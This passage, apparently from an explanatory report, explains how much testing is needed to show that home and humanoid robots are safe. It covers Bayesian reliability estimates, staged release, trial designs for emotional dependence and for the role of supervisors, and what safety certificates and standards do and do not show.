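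For example, the assessor may be 90% sure that the robot is ten times better than its target, with at most one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. In the least favourable case, the robot has exactly that rate with 90% probability, and otherwise is just worse than one per million. After n clean hours, the odds that it meets the target are

(0.9/0.1) × e^(0.0000009n).

These odds reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, after about 830,000 hours. That would take 1,000 robots 104 days instead of 375. But if the assessor starts out only 50% sure, the same calculation gives about 3.3 million hours, so a vague feeling that the company is competent doesn't reduce the hours needed.

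The 90% is hard to justify. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if a maker's previous n products all met the strict target, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight successes in a row, with products similar enough for the earlier results to apply to the next. Few makers of home robots have sold eight similar products, let alone shown that each one met such a target.

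*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) adapts the method for self-driving cars and allows for failures during the test. Earlier versions assumed there would be none, which is reasonable for a nuclear shutdown system but not for AI.

A thousand simulated flats running at 100 times normal speed would complete 3 million hours of testing in 30 hours. Littlewood and Strigini agreed in 2011 that faster computers had made enormous tests feasible, but pointed out that the doubt then becomes whether the test is trustworthy. For example, a simulation would include a woman hanging her handbag on the robot's arm only if a programmer had thought of it.

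That leaves staged release, in which the maker starts with a few closely watched robots and adds more as clean hours accumulate:

| Stage | Hours, at eight a day | Upper bound per million hours if nothing dangerous happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 robots for 90 days | 14,400 | 208 |
| 200 robots for 180 days | 288,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 robots for 375 days | 3,000,000 | 1 |

The first users take a risk that nobody can yet measure well, and the 20 people in the first stage should know that they are helping to measure it. After a first stage without dangerous failures, the true rate could still be 208 per million hours, and the second stage would then produce about 60 dangerous failures if it ran to the end. The maker therefore has to decide in advance to halt after the first dangerous failure. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems could start with looser requirements, but said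 that accepting this risk would be a social and political decision.

### Dependence takes longer to measure

For psychological harm, the number of people tested often matters more than the number of hours. If 300 users try the robot and none of them has a particular bad outcome, such as giving money to a scammer on the robot's advice, the upper bound on its rate is 3/300, or 1%. Among 100,000 customers, that could still mean up to 1,000 cases.

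Dependence is harder to measure because lonely people also withdraw from others when they have no robot. If a user stops calling her friends, the robot may have caused it, or her friends may have died. A maker therefore needs a comparison group. Some participants could get the full robot, and others a version that gives reminders and fetches things but doesn't make small talk. The difference between the groups would show the effect of the conversation.

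Suppose 10% of women like her would lose much of their contact with other people over a year without a talking robot, and the robot raises this to 15%. A trial would need about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If a fifth of the participants die, move into care or drop out, the trial would have to recruit about 1,700 people in total.

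The follow-up should last at least a year. PARO's novelty wore off within ten weeks, and the best-known chatbot trial lasted four weeks, so a short trial could end while users were still enjoying something new. Before the trial starts, the researchers should decide how much lost contact counts as harm. At the end, they should switch off the conversation for a week, with the users' consent, to see who struggles without it.

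Such a trial would cost far more than a benchmark of test questions, and a small company might not be able to afford it. The company could still sell the robot as a reminder device and leave out the evening chats until it had the evidence.

### With and without a supervisor

Most published trials have a supervisor standing by, so the premise that engineering alone keeps the robot safe needs a different test. If the robot hurts no one in a supervised trial, the supervisor may be the reason. The 2026 survey of AI-run robots makes a related point about robots in service, where a lack of recorded harm may reflect little use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or luck.

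A fair test would put the same robot and software in 100 homes for two periods of 90 days. In one period, a remote supervisor watches and may step in at any time. In the other, an observer watches the same camera feed but may stop the robot only when someone is about to get hurt. Half the homes start with the supervisor and the other half with the observer. Users agree to both arrangements but don't know which one they have at any given time, because people who think help is available may take more risks.

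The researchers count every intervention. If the daughter rings to say that the tablets have changed, or a neighbour frees the robot from a rug, somebody other than the engineers has kept it working. They should also log the cause and length of each intervention. In *Practice Is Not Free*, most of the human time recorded under one of the rules was due to cubes that the robot had knocked out of reach, not to the rule itself. One of these repairs took 130 seconds. Without a record of causes, that study's researchers could easily have blamed the rule.

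Each period gives 72,000 hours of use. The results might look like this:

| | Supervised | Observer only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interventions | 36 | Not allowed |
| Emergency stops and injuries | 1 | 9 |

The supervisors stepped in 36 times but prevented only about eight dangerous events, so most of their interventions were probably unnecessary. They still made a difference, since a split as uneven as nine to one would happen by chance only about 2% of the time if the events were unrelated. Without supervisors, the robot had 125 dangerous events per million hours, far above the target of one.

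Even if the observers had seen no dangerous events, the upper bound would be about 42 per million hours. A trial of this size can therefore refute the claim that engineering is enough, but can't confirm it. Confirming it would take the same 3 million hours as before, but without anyone ready to help, and an ethics committee should refuse that until the smaller trial has gone well.

### What a certificate shows

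Most buyers will never see a safety case, but they may see a certificate, which shows that someone checked a particular version of the robot against a particular standard. This is valuable for a stop circuit, a battery or the force of an arm, where a test on one robot is good evidence about the next one made. A certificate doesn't cover uses outside the standard's scope, and it may no longer apply after a major update.

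Safety standards for humanoid robots are incomplete. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French trade magazine's guide, reports that the guide examined five ISO texts meant to cover the safety of humanoids and legged robots and found that none had been published. It also notes that the applicable rules depend on what the robot does. The same machine may need to meet different standards in a factory and a home, so a family can't rely on a certificate the maker obtained for warehouse work.

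China is moving faster, with a draft plan from its industry ministry that calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including methods for testing and evaluation, according to People's Daily Online's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Companies help write such standards. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes the role of Daimon, which specialises in robotic touch and vision. Its expertise is useful, but the firm also has an interest in what the tests measure.

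A pass mark, such as the 90% for one-armed grasping in China's new standards, also means little without the number of trials. According to *Physical AI*, a robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 attempts may still have a true success rate as low as 83.2%. By the same calculation, a robot would need 36 successes in a row to show a true rate above 90%. Even then, the test would measure how well the robot grasps, not how often it grabs a hand by mistake.

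Polished demonstrations provide even less evidence. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) argues that they show what a robot can do in ideal conditions, not how it handles the rare, messy situations that determine whether it is safe. His main source, Erikk Cass of the company iMerit, says homes contain children, pets, clutter and half-hidden objects. A buyer who sees a flawless video should ask how many hours the robot has run near people in such homes and how often someone had to step in.
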